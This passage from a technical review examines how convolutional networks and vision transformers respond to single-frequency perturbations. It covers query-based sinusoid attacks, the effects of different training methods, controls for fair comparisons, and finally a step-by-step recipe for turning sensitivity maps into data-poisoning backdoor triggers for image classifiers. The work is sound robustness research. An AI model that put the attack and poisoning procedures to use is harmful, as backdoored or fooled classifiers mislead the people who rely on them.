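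The sinusoid has the same sign and phase for every image, with the phase fixed by the formula at an eighth of a cycle. All the stripes are grey, but the theory allows the worst wave to be coloured, so searching over the colour channels might find stronger attacks.

Testing each of the 514 distinct waves of a 32×32 grid on 100 images takes 51,400 queries, plus 100 for the clean images. On a 224×224 grid, the same search takes 2.5 million queries. An attacker can reduce this number because neighbouring frequencies tend to have similar effects. The response of a kernel with three weights changes slowly with frequency, so the kernel can't respond to only one wave. To check this, Tsuzuku and Sato trained 3×3 convolutional layers to respond as strongly as possible to one chosen wave on a 32×32 grid, and the layers also responded strongly to waves of similar frequency. They therefore suggest Bayesian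 optimisation, which uses the results of earlier queries to choose the next one.

The attack needs no gradients, confidence scores or substitute network, which is an advantage over many attacks that researchers call black-box. According to *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025), most evaluations of transferable attacks assume that the attacker knows the training dataset and the list of classes. A single-wave search still needs some suitable images to send to the classifier, and Tsuzuku and Sato drew theirs from the same datasets they used for evaluation.

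### How many predictions one wave changes

For small images, Tsuzuku and Sato chose a separate frequency for each combination of dataset and network. They limited the perturbation's L-infinity norm to 10/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and to 30/255 on the other datasets. The table gives the wave's fooling rate as a percentage, with the rate for random noise under the same limit in brackets.

| Dataset | LeNet | WideResNet | VGG | DenseNet |
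|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 63.3 (5.0) | 82.3 (8.1) | 72.2 (6.8) | 50.7 (5.4) |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.4 (13.0) | 93.7 (26.4) | 95.8 (25.9) | 72.3 (22.5) |
| SVHN | 64.9 (3.1) | 90.8 (5.2) | 0.0 (0.0) | 50.5 (4.6) |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 12.5 (5.4) | 48.1 (11.4) | 83.7 (8.3) | 56.9 (12.6) |
| MNIST (digits) | 0.4 (0.1) | 90.2 (55.8) | 0.1 (0.0) | 0.2 (0.1) |

On CIFAR-10, the wave changed roughly nine to thirteen times as many predictions as the noise. In a second control, turning one pixel white changed almost no predictions in any setting, even though on CIFAR-10 this can have as large an L2 norm as a wave at the 10/255 limit. The size of the perturbation therefore doesn't explain the result.

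The attack failed on MNIST for three of the four networks. Tsuzuku and Sato suspect that the networks learn the true signal better because the digits are uniform and easy. WideResNet was the exception, but random noise also changed 55.8% of its predictions, so its 90.2% fooling rate is weak evidence that it is particularly sensitive to waves. VGG's fooling rate of zero on SVHN could mean that the network is extremely robust or that it assigns every image to the same class. Reporting clean accuracy beside the fooling rate would rule out the second possibility.

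Choosing the highest cell of a map also exaggerates the attack's success rate. In the CIFAR maps, some waves appeared to change close to 90% or 99% of the predictions of VGG and WideResNet. When Tsuzuku and Sato evaluated the chosen frequencies separately, the rates for these networks were between 72.2% and 95.8%. Each map cell came from a single batch, so part of the difference is probably due to choosing cells that were high by chance.

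On ImageNet they made the test harder by using one frequency for all four networks and all images. They also tried the sign of the wave, which gives sharp-edged stripes of constant brightness. They compared both patterns with universal perturbations precomputed by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues.

| Perturbation | L-infinity limit | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
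| Random noise | 10/255 | 8.2% | 8.5% | 11.5% | 9.5% |
| Sinusoid | 10/255 | 34.6% | 38.7% | 49.7% | 36.8% |
| Sign of sinusoid | 10/255 | 44.1% | 40.1% | 53.3% | 39.5% |
| Optimised universal perturbation | 10/255 | 45.5% | 49.7% | 64.8% | 56.0% |
| Random noise | 20/255 | 14.9% | 16.1% | 19.7% | 16.7% |
| Sinusoid | 20/255 | 62.3% | 68.5% | 76.3% | 63.5% |
| Sign of sinusoid | 20/255 | 74.1% | 66.9% | 79.0% | 62.5% |

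Perturbations with the same L-infinity limit can have different L2 norms. The root-mean-square pixel change is 0.71 of the limit for a sinusoid, the full limit for the sign of the sinusoid, and 0.58 of the limit for uniform noise, so the sinusoid's L2 norm is about 22% larger than the noise's. This difference can't account for the sinusoid changing more predictions than noise, because noise at 20/255 still changed fewer than the sinusoid did at 10/255. However, the signed sinusoid may outperform the plain one only because its L2 norm is larger.

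At 10/255, the single wave's fooling rate was between two-thirds and just over three-quarters of that of the optimised perturbations. But Tsuzuku and Sato applied ready-made perturbations to networks they had trained themselves, so the comparison underestimates what an attacker with full access to the target could do. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021) optimised perturbations against each of five ImageNet networks and changed between 86.0% and 94.4% of the predictions at the same limit.

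For the ImageNet test, Tsuzuku and Sato chose the frequency by averaging the maps of four networks and picking the highest cell, then tested the wave on the same four networks. The result shows that these networks share a weakness. To show that the wave also works on an unfamiliar network, they would have to choose the frequency from three networks' maps and test the wave on the fourth.

### Whether convolution is the cause

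Tsuzuku and Sato repeated their maps with a multilayer perceptron, which has no convolutions and connects every first-layer unit to every pixel. It had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. In most cases it had no strongly sensitive frequencies and was more robust to the waves than the convolutional networks were. The theory predicts this, because a perceptron has no shared filter to make it especially sensitive to waves. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of convolution, because a perceptron also differs from a WideResNet in depth and in how well it learns to classify photographs.

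A closer test needs networks that differ in fewer respects. Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, compared four kinds of network on CIFAR-10: fully connected networks, convolutional networks with kernels as wide as the image, ordinary convolutional networks with small kernels, and locally connected networks, which use small windows but different weights at each position. They computed adversarial perturbations for individual images and averaged their spectra. The small-kernel convolutional networks had the most energy at high frequencies. The locally connected networks had less, especially the deeper ones, so the effect requires shared weights as well as small windows.

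Ortega Caro and colleagues then planted a faint high-frequency signal for each class in both the training and test images. A three-layer linear convolutional network with small kernels learned to use the signal and reached 98.5% accuracy. The locally connected network reached 54.7%, and the fully connected one reached 41.2%, about what a fully connected linear network achieves without the signal. This is strong evidence that convolution affects which frequencies a network can exploit, which also matters for sinusoidal backdoor triggers. They attribute the effect to the uncertainty principle of Fourier analysis, by which a kernel confined to a few pixels can't be confined to a few frequencies.

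The high-frequency bias also depends on the dataset. It appeared on CIFAR-100 but not on MNIST, which has no useful information at high frequencies, and Ortega Caro and colleagues conclude that architecture and dataset act together. This fits the results of the single-wave attack, whose fooling rate on LeNet fell from 63.3% on CIFAR-10 to 0.4% on MNIST, even though the perturbation limit was three times as large on MNIST. The convolution theorem can't explain that drop because it holds for any weights, including random ones. It predicts that the worst input to a linear network is a wave, but the wave's frequency and the strength of the response depend on the learned weights.

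Tsuzuku and Sato also attribute the lower fooling rates of LeNet and DenseNet to max-pooling, a nonlinear step that keeps only the largest value in each small window. That explanation is doubtful because the standard VGG design also has max-pooling layers, yet VGG had the highest fooling rates on CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST.

More recent work has found that sensitivity depends on more than the architecture. *FastDINOv2* (2025) compares vision models trained with and without a curriculum that starts from coarse image content, and their error maps differ across the frequency range. In vision-language models, the prompt may matter too. *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* (2026) criticises earlier work for treating frequency preference as a property of the vision system alone. It also cites Tsuzuku and Sato among studies showing that convolutional networks rely on fine detail,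 but the ImageNet networks Tsuzuku and Sato tested were relatively robust to high frequencies and more sensitive to low and middle ones.

### The spectra of other adversarial perturbations

If networks are weak at certain frequencies, perturbations optimised without regard to frequency should concentrate there. Tsuzuku and Sato Fourier-transformed six universal perturbations from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, one each for VGG-16, VGG-19, VGG-F, CaffeNet, ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet. Compared with random noise and average ImageNet pictures, the perturbations had spectra that resembled the sensitivity maps, with an emphasis on low and middle frequencies. They compared the spectra with the maps by eye, and the maps came from different trained networks than the perturbations did.

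They did the same on the smaller datasets for the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same amount in the direction that raises the loss. These perturbations had almost all of their energy at the sensitive frequencies, which were often not the highest ones and differed between datasets and networks. The Fourier transform of the loss gradient gives the sensitivity to small waves, so a perturbation built from the gradient's signs should have a similar spectrum. The agreement is therefore more useful as a check that the maps are correct than as independent evidence.

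Zhang and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion, that universal perturbations which fool most images are "strictly" a high-frequency phenomenon. They applied a filter during optimisation so that the perturbation could use only some frequencies. Restricting it to low frequencies reduced the fooling rate. Removing the low frequencies reduced the rate much less, from 94.4% to 90.1% on VGG-19.

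Much of the disagreement comes from where "high" begins. The filter in the VGG-19 experiment removes only waves with fewer than 30 cycles in both directions, out of a possible 112. That is about 7% of the frequencies, and the rest include many that Tsuzuku and Sato would call middle. Zhang and colleagues set the boundary even lower in another experiment, combining the frequencies below about 10 cycles from one photograph with the higher frequencies from another. VGG-19 assigned 20.4% of these hybrids to the class of the photograph that supplied the higher frequencies and 0.5% to the class of the other. Both papers' results are consistent with networks that respond strongly to patterns a few pixels wide or somewhat wider. Neither of the VGG-19 experiments tests whether the highest frequencies are the most harmful, so neither supports the word "strictly".

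### Procedural noise and newer models

At about the same time, Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018) tried patterns used for textures in computer graphics, in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*. Of these patterns, Gabor noise is the most similar to a sinusoid. It consists of copies of a small patch of waves, scattered over the image. The waves all have the same wavelength and fade toward the edge of each patch. Perlin noise interpolates between random gradients on a grid, and Co and colleagues passed the result through a sine function to give it sharp bands. Each kind of noise has only four adjustable parameters.

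One study tested Gabor and Perlin noise patterns, 1,000 of each, on 5,000 ImageNet pictures with a perturbation limit of 16/255. On Inception v3, the best Gabor pattern produced an error rate of 61.8% and the best Perlin pattern 73.2%, while random noise typically produced 27.0%. The same Perlin pattern produced error rates of 86.7% on VGG-19 and 45.9% on a network trained to resist adversarial examples, which were 57 and 26 percentage points above those networks' error rates on unaltered images. The results don't show that textures are stronger than single waves, because the limit was 1.6 times the 10/255 that most universal attacks use.

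The effect of frequency depended on the kind of noise. Gabor patterns caused more errors at longer wavelengths on all five networks, while Perlin noise caused more errors with more closely spaced bands on the four ordinary networks. The fifth network, which was adversarially trained, was more susceptible to coarser patterns for both kinds of noise. This fits a later finding in *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) that adversarial fine-tuning makes the early layers of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, filter out high frequencies.

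Co and colleagues also ran the kind of search that Tsuzuku and Sato had suggested, using Bayesian optimisation over the four parameters. They report an average of fewer than 10 queries per successful attack, while the best earlier method needed about 1,000 per image. *On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense*, a 2021 follow-up, argues that the way Perlin noise is drawn may limit its performance as an attack.

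These fooling rates are now mainly of historical interest because they come from convolutional networks designed between the 1990s and 2016. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and relate the patches to one another, with little or no convolution. Ortega Caro and colleagues trained several on CIFAR-10 and compared them with a ResNet-18 of similar accuracy, about 80%. Adversarial perturbations for the transformers had more energy at low frequencies than those for the ResNet, and smaller patches shifted the energy towards higher frequencies. The transformers were still vulnerable, but a wave chosen from a ResNet's map may fail on a transformer that is vulnerable at other frequencies.

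Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, measured sensitivity on 1,000 ImageNet images for a ResNet-50, a vision transformer and an adversarially trained WideResNet. They divided each image into small blocks, typically 8×8 pixels, and added random amounts of one cosine pattern to all the blocks, rather than adding one wave across the whole image. For all three networks, the loss was generally highest at low frequencies and fell unevenly as frequency increased.

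They also asked whether an attacker could predict the sensitive frequencies from the images alone, without querying the network. For brightness, the correlation between a network's sensitivity and the variation in clean images was 0.81 for the transformer and 0.70 for the WideResNet, but only 0.03 for the ResNet-50. The paper calls the ResNet-50 correlation strong, but this is true only for the two colour channels. Even so, Liu and colleagues preferred image statistics to a measured sensitivity map for their attack. Targeting the most sensitive frequencies of a known network worked only marginally better than using image statistics, and targeting those same frequencies did much worse on a network with a different architecture.

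Researchers still use single waves for diagnosis. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, another 2026 paper, adds them to CIFAR-10 images to compare networks with most of their weights removed, and averages the performance loss over all frequencies into one robustness score per network. That average is useful for ranking training methods, but it hides the effect of the worst wave, which an attacker would choose.

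## How to compare sensitivity maps across training methods and architectures

Two networks with identical layers can have very different sensitivity maps if they were trained differently. Comparing a convolutional network with a transformer therefore provides little evidence about the effect of architecture unless the two were trained similarly.

### Training one network in different ways

Yin and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and varied the training. For CIFAR-10 they used Wide ResNet-28-10, a convolutional network with 28 layers. Their "natural" training only flipped and cropped the images. Gaussian-noise training also added random noise to every pixel, with a standard deviation of up to 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale. Adversarial training used images that an attack had altered to raise the loss. AutoAugment applied a learned mixture of image transformations. They removed its brightness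 and contrast changes because the later tests included both.

At norm 4, the naturally trained CIFAR-10 network was highly sensitive to every frequency except the lowest. The networks trained on noise or adversarial images were far more robust at high frequencies but somewhat less robust at the lowest ones. For ImageNet, Yin and colleagues mapped ResNet-50 networks at norm 15.7. Training with Gaussian noise again improved robustness at high frequencies and reduced it at the lowest ones. AutoAugment produced the widest area of low error around the lowest frequency, although it made the network less robust at some frequencies. They didn't map an adversarially trained ImageNet network, so their result for adversarial training covers only CIFAR-10.

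They then tested the networks on CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark of 15 kinds of image corruption at five severity levels. Random noise counts as a high-frequency corruption, while fog and contrast changes act mainly on low frequencies. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five levels.

| Training | Clean images | Shot noise | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 96.3 | 67.7 | 90.0 | 82.3 |
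| Gaussian noise | 93.7 | 92.3 | 71.9 | 57.0 |
| Adversarial | 87.3 | 82.8 | 72.6 | 77.0 |
| AutoAugment | 96.9 | 78.3 | 94.6 | 95.3 |

Training with Gaussian noise raised accuracy on shot noise by about 25 points and lowered it on fog by 18, which is consistent with the model's sensitivity map. AutoAugment improved accuracy on every corruption except pixelation.

The result for adversarial training is harder to read because that network was already wrong on almost 13% of clean images, compared with under 4% for the naturally trained one. Its error map would look worse at the lowest frequencies even if the waves there had no effect. Measured from each network's own clean accuracy, fog cost the adversarially trained network 14.6 points and the naturally trained one 6.3, so the trade is real for fog. For contrast it disappears, since the losses were 10.3 and 14.0 points. (Yin and colleagues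 also cite earlier results in which adversarial training reduced accuracy at the highest contrast severity from 85.7% to 55.3%.)

Differences in clean error also affect a test that used noise of norm 8, filtered to a narrow low-frequency band. The naturally trained network made less than half as many errors as either the adversarially trained or the Gaussian-trained network. The adversarially trained network's error was already more than twice the natural network's without any noise. The Gaussian-trained network's clean error was only 1.7 times the natural network's, so the noise increased that ratio.

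The training method also affected attacks on individual images. The adversarial perturbations' energy was spread evenly across frequencies for the naturally trained network, but was mostly at low frequencies for the adversarially trained one, as it is in natural images.

### When a better map goes with worse accuracy

An experiment with fog shows how far a map can mislead. Yin and colleagues measured how much fog typically changes each wave in a CIFAR-10 image, and then generated "fog noise" with the same average spectrum:

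$$\sum_{i,j} a_{i,j}\,U_{i,j},\qquad a_{i,j}\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma_{i,j}^2)$$

Here σ(i,j) matches the typical size of the fog's effect at frequency (i,j). Training on this noise improved the map by making the network more robust to waves at low frequencies, where fog has most of its energy. Accuracy on the actual fog images still fell at every severity.

| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
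| Natural training | 96.1% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
| Fog-noise training | 90.9% | 87.3% | 81.2% | 71.8% | 46.3% |

The gap grew from 5 points in the lightest fog to 28 in the heaviest, so a general loss of accuracy can't explain all of this. Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because natural images have most of their content at low frequencies.

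The way fog noise is built may also matter, because it matches only the typical amplitude of each wave in fog, and its waves are independent of one another and of the picture. Fog itself forms connected patches and reduces the contrast of whatever is behind it. A sensitivity map records the response to one added wave at a time, so it can miss a network's weakness to this kind of change. A claim that a training method protects against fog therefore requires a test on fog images.

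### Whether ImageNet networks are weakest at high or middle frequencies

Yin and colleagues describe their naturally trained ImageNet network as highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Tsuzuku and Sato found their ImageNet networks most sensitive to low and middle frequencies and relatively robust to high ones. Most of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in the frequency range the maps cover and the amplitude of the waves.

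Yin and colleagues' main ImageNet map stops at 31 cycles per image, which is a low or middle frequency on the full scale. A horizontal or vertical wave at the map's edge has a wavelength of about seven pixels. In their full map at norm 40, error is almost total around the centre, where the low frequencies are, so the highest frequencies, near the edges, were not the most harmful.

Yin and colleagues also used stronger waves, with a largest pixel change about 4.5 times Tsuzuku and Sato's limit of 10/255 on CIFAR-10 and about 2.5 times on ImageNet. This extra strength could have hidden differences between frequencies that weaker waves would reveal. Repeating the maps at norms of about 0.9 for CIFAR-10 and 6.2 for ImageNet would match Tsuzuku and Sato's limit and test this explanation.

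### Maps of vision transformers

*Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (Paul and Chen, 2021) maps the sensitivity of three ImageNet classifiers. ViT L-16 is a vision transformer with 305 million parameters and 16×16-pixel patches, and BiT is an enlarged convolutional ResNet with 388 million parameters. Both were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a collection of about 14 million photographs. The third is an ordinary ResNet-50 with 26 million parameters, trained only on the usual thousand-class ImageNet. Paul and Chen added waves to 1,000 images but don't state the waves' norm. They summarise each map by its percentiles, so the median below is the error rate at a typical frequency.

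| Error rate in the map | ResNet-50 | BiT | ViT L-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 21.8% | 13.9% | 6.7% |
| Median | 40.4% | 16.4% | 7.6% |
| 95th percentile | 63.6% | 24.9% | 15.1% |

The transformer was the least sensitive, but its architecture probably accounts for only part of its advantage. At the median, it was 32.8 points better than ResNet-50. BiT, which is convolutional, was 24 points better than ResNet-50, almost three-quarters of the transformer's advantage. Paul and Chen suggest that the larger training set and the greater width of the networks may be responsible.

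The map's percentages may measure something other than error, such as changed predictions. In a separate test on 1,000 unaltered images, ViT L-16 had an accuracy of 83%, or an error rate of 17%. Its reported median error with waves added was less than half of that, and adding a wave is unlikely to correct so many mistakes. The order of the three networks may still be right, but the numbers aren't comparable with those in Yin and colleagues' maps.

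Bai, Yuan and colleagues (2022) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components*. They mapped ViT-B, a smaller transformer with 87 million parameters, at norm 15.7 over the whole ImageNet validation set and found it highly sensitive at high frequencies. However, this network was trained only on the thousand-class ImageNet, and "high" again means the edge of a map that stops at 31 cycles.

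The two papers also compare their transformers with different baselines. Paul and Chen's transformer is insensitive relative to a ResNet-50. Bai and colleagues' is sensitive relative to a version of itself that spent 200 of its 300 epochs in a mild form of adversarial training, and they show no convolutional map for comparison. Both descriptions could be accurate even if the two transformers were alike. The transformers also differed in size and training data, and neither paper has results that separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the baseline.

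Adversarial training can also have very different effects on clean accuracy. Bai and colleagues trained their second network on clean images combined with perturbations of at most 2/255, then finished with 100 epochs of normal training. Its sensitivity map improved, especially at high frequencies, and its clean accuracy rose from 82.0% to 83.2%. Yin and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, by contrast, lost nine percentage points of clean accuracy.

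Sensitivity to a frequency also differs from the ability to use it, because a network may extract little information from a band and still make mistakes when an attacker adds a strong wave there. When Bai and colleagues filtered the validation images, ViT-B was more accurate than ResNet-50 on low frequencies and less accurate on high ones, yet it was highly sensitive to high-frequency waves. Data augmentation also affected accuracy on the filtered images. CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, helped most on low-frequency images, and RandAugment, which applies random transformations, on high-frequency ones.

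### Attacks in different frequency bands

Adversarial attacks can also show which frequencies a model is sensitive to. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) computed a perturbation for each image, split it into low and high frequencies, and added one part at a time. The table gives accuracy in per cent at an L-infinity limit of 0.01.

| Network | Extra training images | Clean | Low part added | High part added |
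|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 14 million | 75.7 | 55.8 | 33.4 |
| ViT-B/16 behind ResNet layers | 14 million | 84.0 | 79.0 | 7.3 |
| ResNet-50 (32x4d) | None | 77.6 | 59.0 | 3.3 |
| ResNet-50 (swsl) | 940 million | 81.2 | 71.6 | 2.2 |
| ConvNeXt-S, a newer convolutional network | None | 82.7 | 76.4 | 6.8 |

The first two rows are the closest to a controlled test of architecture. Both networks used the same extra dataset and a similar transformer, but one received its input through convolutional layers and was much more vulnerable to the high-frequency part. The two ResNet-50 rows suggest that extra training images alone don't remove the weakness, which makes network size a more likely reason for BiT's low sensitivity. This inference is tentative because Paul and Chen tested single waves, while Shao and colleagues tested perturbations tailored to each image.

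Shao and colleagues computed each perturbation without any frequency limit and filtered it afterwards. This is a flaw for the low-frequency column, because if the attack on a network put little energy into low frequencies, the low part was weak and the network looked robust there. The filters also omit about a quarter of all patterns. The low part contains patterns of up to about 16 cycles in both directions, and the high part contains those above 16 cycles in both directions, so patterns that are low-frequency in one direction and high-frequency in the other appear in neither.

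Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, argued that ordinary attacks mostly add high-frequency changes, which biases them against convolutional networks. They built three versions of one attack, which altered the image's pixels, Fourier amplitudes or Fourier phases, and compared them at equal PSNR rather than at a fixed norm. ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 were trained on ImageNet-1k, whereas the main transformers were first trained on ImageNet-21k.

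Pixel changes were the most effective attack on the ResNets, while phase changes were the most effective on the ViTs and on Swin-B, a transformer that applies attention within local windows. When the attacks were strong enough to succeed often, the transformers were at least as robust as the ResNets to pixel changes but more vulnerable to phase and amplitude changes. This pattern did not hold for perturbations so faint that PSNR exceeded 45 to 50 dB, where some transformers were about as robust as the ResNets to phase and amplitude changes.

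Phase attacks are biased toward low frequencies. Shifting the phase of a coefficient F by an angle δ changes it by 2|F|·sin(|δ|/2), so the same shift has a larger effect on a larger coefficient, and the largest coefficients in photographs are mostly at low frequencies. Even so, the attack on ResNet-50 put most of its distortion at high frequencies, while the attacks on the transformers put theirs at low ones, so the networks must differ in which frequencies they are vulnerable to.

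We can be less sure how well the attack searched. On ResNet-50, an attack restricted to the highest band did better than one that could use every frequency. The unrestricted attack could have chosen the same perturbation, so it must have failed to find it. Paul and Chen used DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters a prediction, and found nearly the opposite pattern to Kim and colleagues. The perturbations were mostly low-frequency for ResNet-50 and BiT but spread across the whole spectrum for a ViT. As Yin and colleagues point out, a perturbation's spectrum depends on how the attacker constructs it. A wave-by-wave map avoids this problem because the experimenter chooses every perturbation in advance.

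| Study | Transformer and its training data | Compared with | Perturbation | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul and Chen | ViT L-16, ImageNet-21k | BiT, ResNet-50 | Single waves, norm not stated | Transformer least sensitive |
| Bai and colleagues | ViT-B, ImageNet | The same network with adversarial training | Single waves, L2 norm 15.7 | Highly sensitive at the high end of a cropped map |
| Shao and colleagues | ViT-B/16, ImageNet-21k | ResNets, ConvNeXt, hybrids | Filtered attacks, L-infinity up to 0.1 | More robust to high-frequency parts |
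| Kim and colleagues | ViT, Swin, DeiT, mostly ImageNet-21k | ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 | Pixel, amplitude and phase attacks at equal PSNR | More vulnerable to strong phase attacks |

State-space models such as Vision Mamba are harder to compare with other architectures. Wu and Zhang map how much Vision Mamba's loss rises under sinusoidal perturbations, but they don't report the size of those perturbations, so readers can't compare their map with an error map of a ResNet or a ViT.

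### Why the training data affects sensitivity

Ortiz-Jimenez, Modas and colleagues (2020) propose in *Hold me tight!* that a network's sensitivity depends on the data, because the network is sensitive along the directions it uses to separate the classes. Krishnamachari and colleagues report that the 2020 team measured the distance from an image to the network's decision boundary along cosine patterns of different frequencies. If the distance is short, a small wave is enough to change the prediction.

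An example shows how this could produce Yin and colleagues' results. Suppose each picture of a cat or a dog contains one slow wave and one fast wave. The slow wave's amplitude averages +10 in cats and −10 in dogs, with a standard deviation of 10 in each class. The fast wave's amplitude averages +1 and −1, with a standard deviation of 1. The two waves separate the classes equally well, but the fast one is much fainter.

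If the amplitudes are independent and normally distributed, the best classifier weights each one by its average in cats divided by its variance. The weights are 10/100 = 0.1 for the slow wave and 1/1 = 1 for the fast wave. An average cat then scores 0.1×10 + 1×1 = 2, and the boundary is at 0. An attacker can reach the boundary by changing either the slow wave by 20 or the fast wave by 2.

If training adds noise with a variance of 9 to both amplitudes, the slow wave's variance rises only from 100 to 109, but the fast wave's rises from 1 to 10. The fast wave's weight therefore drops to a tenth of what it was.

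| Training | Weight of slow wave | Weight of fast wave | Change needed in slow wave | Change needed in fast wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 0.1 | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| With noise | 0.092 | 0.1 | 11 | 10 |

The classifier becomes five times as robust to the fast wave but loses almost half its robustness to the slow one. Yin and colleagues' maps show the same kind of trade-off for Gaussian noise. The classifier loses low-frequency robustness because it now gets most of its score from the slow wave, so an attacker who cancels that wave has less of the score left to overcome.

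The explanation requires photographs to contain class information at both low and high frequencies. Yin and colleagues showed that they do by training and testing ImageNet networks on heavily filtered pictures. Accuracy was above 30% on pictures reduced to blobs of colour, and above 50% on pictures reduced to high-frequency detail that people can barely see.

But the example assumes that useful information is spread equally across frequencies, so it predicts more sensitivity where images vary less. Liu and colleagues found the opposite in a vision transformer, which was more sensitive to brightness patterns that varied more in clean images. Either the useful information is concentrated at the frequencies that vary most, or the architecture makes some frequencies easier to use than others. The convolutional front end in Shao and colleagues' comparison is evidence that architecture matters.

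Changing the training loss can also change sensitivity, even when the images stay the same. Krishnamachari and colleagues added a penalty that discourages the network from concentrating its gradient in chosen frequency bands. Different versions of the penalty pushed the same architecture towards low, middle or high frequencies, or towards equal use of all of them.

Training with a teacher network can have a similar effect. Kim and colleagues tested two versions of DeiT-S, a small transformer. The version that learned from a convolutional network's predictions was most vulnerable to pixel changes, as the ResNets were. The version without a teacher was more vulnerable to phase changes, as the other transformers were.

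### Controls for a fair comparison

Networks compared across architectures should have the same training images, augmentation and approximate size, and neither should have learned from a teacher of the other type. Researchers disagree about whether they should also share a training recipe. Kim and colleagues cite *Are Transformers More Robust than CNNs?* (2021), which used a common recipe and found the two architectures similarly robust. Shao and colleagues object that a single recipe may suit one architecture better, so they tested networks whose designers had tuned them separately. Reporting both comparisons would show whether the conclusion depends on the recipe.

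Researchers who can't train their own networks can compare published ones that differ in a single respect. Kim and colleagues compared a ViT-B trained on ImageNet-21k with one trained only on the thousand-class ImageNet. The extra data made the model more robust to attacks strong enough to push PSNR below 45 dB, but less robust to weaker ones. Testing at a single perturbation norm could therefore have supported either conclusion.

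The waves should have the same size in pixel values, so they should be added before each network's own standardisation step. Every map should cover the same frequencies and give them in cycles per image. Input resolution also matters, because 31 cycles across 224 pixels is a faster change from pixel to pixel than 31 cycles across 384. On a transformer with 16-pixel patches and a 224-pixel input, waves with 14, 28 or 42 cycles in each direction repeat exactly from patch to patch. Those frequencies are worth inspecting separately, and at more than one phase, since an average over a ring could hide an unusual response.

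The comparison must also account for each network's error on clean images. Researchers can subtract this error or use only images that all the networks classify correctly, as Paul and Chen did when they compared how quickly the loss rises during an attack. Using only these images makes the starting error zero for every network, but it favours easy images, so researchers should report how many they excluded.

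Batch normalisation can also make sensitivity maps differ, though less obviously, because the same network can keep more than one set of normalisation parameters. Merchant, Zoph and Cubuk (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Benefit from Split BatchNorms?*, trained networks with one set for strongly altered images and another for clean or mildly altered ones. Choosing between the sets at test time traded accuracy on clean images against robustness to corruption. A map of such a network should be labelled with the set used.

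Finally, each training method needs several runs from different random starting weights. If two naturally trained networks differ by ten points at some frequency, a ten-point difference there between a naturally trained network and a noise-trained one is weak evidence that the noise caused the difference.

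## How sensitivity maps are turned into backdoor triggers

A sensitivity map is specific to one trained network, so an attacker placing a trigger at the victim's most sensitive frequencies needs that network or a close substitute. Two attacks avoid this problem by assuming that the attacker controls training. Hammoud and Ghanem's attack replaces the most sensitive Fourier coefficients of each poisoned image with fixed values. Wu and Zhang's attack, BadViM, adds random noise at the most sensitive frequencies and also changes the training loss.

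### What the attacker must control

In Hammoud and Ghanem's method, the attacker chooses the frequencies, alters some training images, gives them the target label, and then trains the network as usual. This uses only part of the power that an outside trainer has. Someone who only supplied data could do the same with a sensitivity map from a substitute network, as long as nobody noticed the wrong labels.

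BadViM requires full control of training, because the attacker designs the loss function, modifies the training data and reads the network's hidden states as it trains. Someone who only supplies data could not carry out the attack, but anyone who downloads a trained model from an untrusted source is exposed to it.

In both attacks, the attacker must also alter images at test time, on the pixel grid that the network receives. Suppose a system shrinks an uploaded photograph to 256 pixels and then keeps the central 224. A wave with 50 cycles across the 256-pixel image has 43.75 cycles across the 224-pixel crop, which falls between two cells of the map. An attacker who can only upload photographs would have to allow for this preprocessing.

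### Replacing coefficients instead of adding a wave

Hammoud and Ghanem build the trigger and the poisoned network as follows.

1. Train a clean network on the victim's data, using the victim's architecture.
2. Map its error rate, and record the k most sensitive frequencies in a mask M, which is 1 at those frequencies and 0 elsewhere.
3. Choose one value for each colour channel and enter it at the same k frequencies in an array A, which is 0 elsewhere.
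4. In each image to be poisoned, replace the k coefficients of every channel S with the values in A.
5. Give these images the target label and train a new network on the whole dataset.

The one difference between their map and Yin and colleagues' is that the formula, as printed, uses one random sign for a whole batch of images instead of one for each image, so the gradient term doesn't cancel in the average.

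Step 4 has the formula

$$S' = \mathcal F^{-1}\big(\mathcal F(S)\odot(1-M)+A\big)$$

where ⊙ multiplies the arrays cell by cell. Subtracting the original image gives the change in pixels:

$$S'-S=\mathcal F^{-1}(A)-\mathcal F^{-1}\big(M\odot\mathcal F(S)\big)$$

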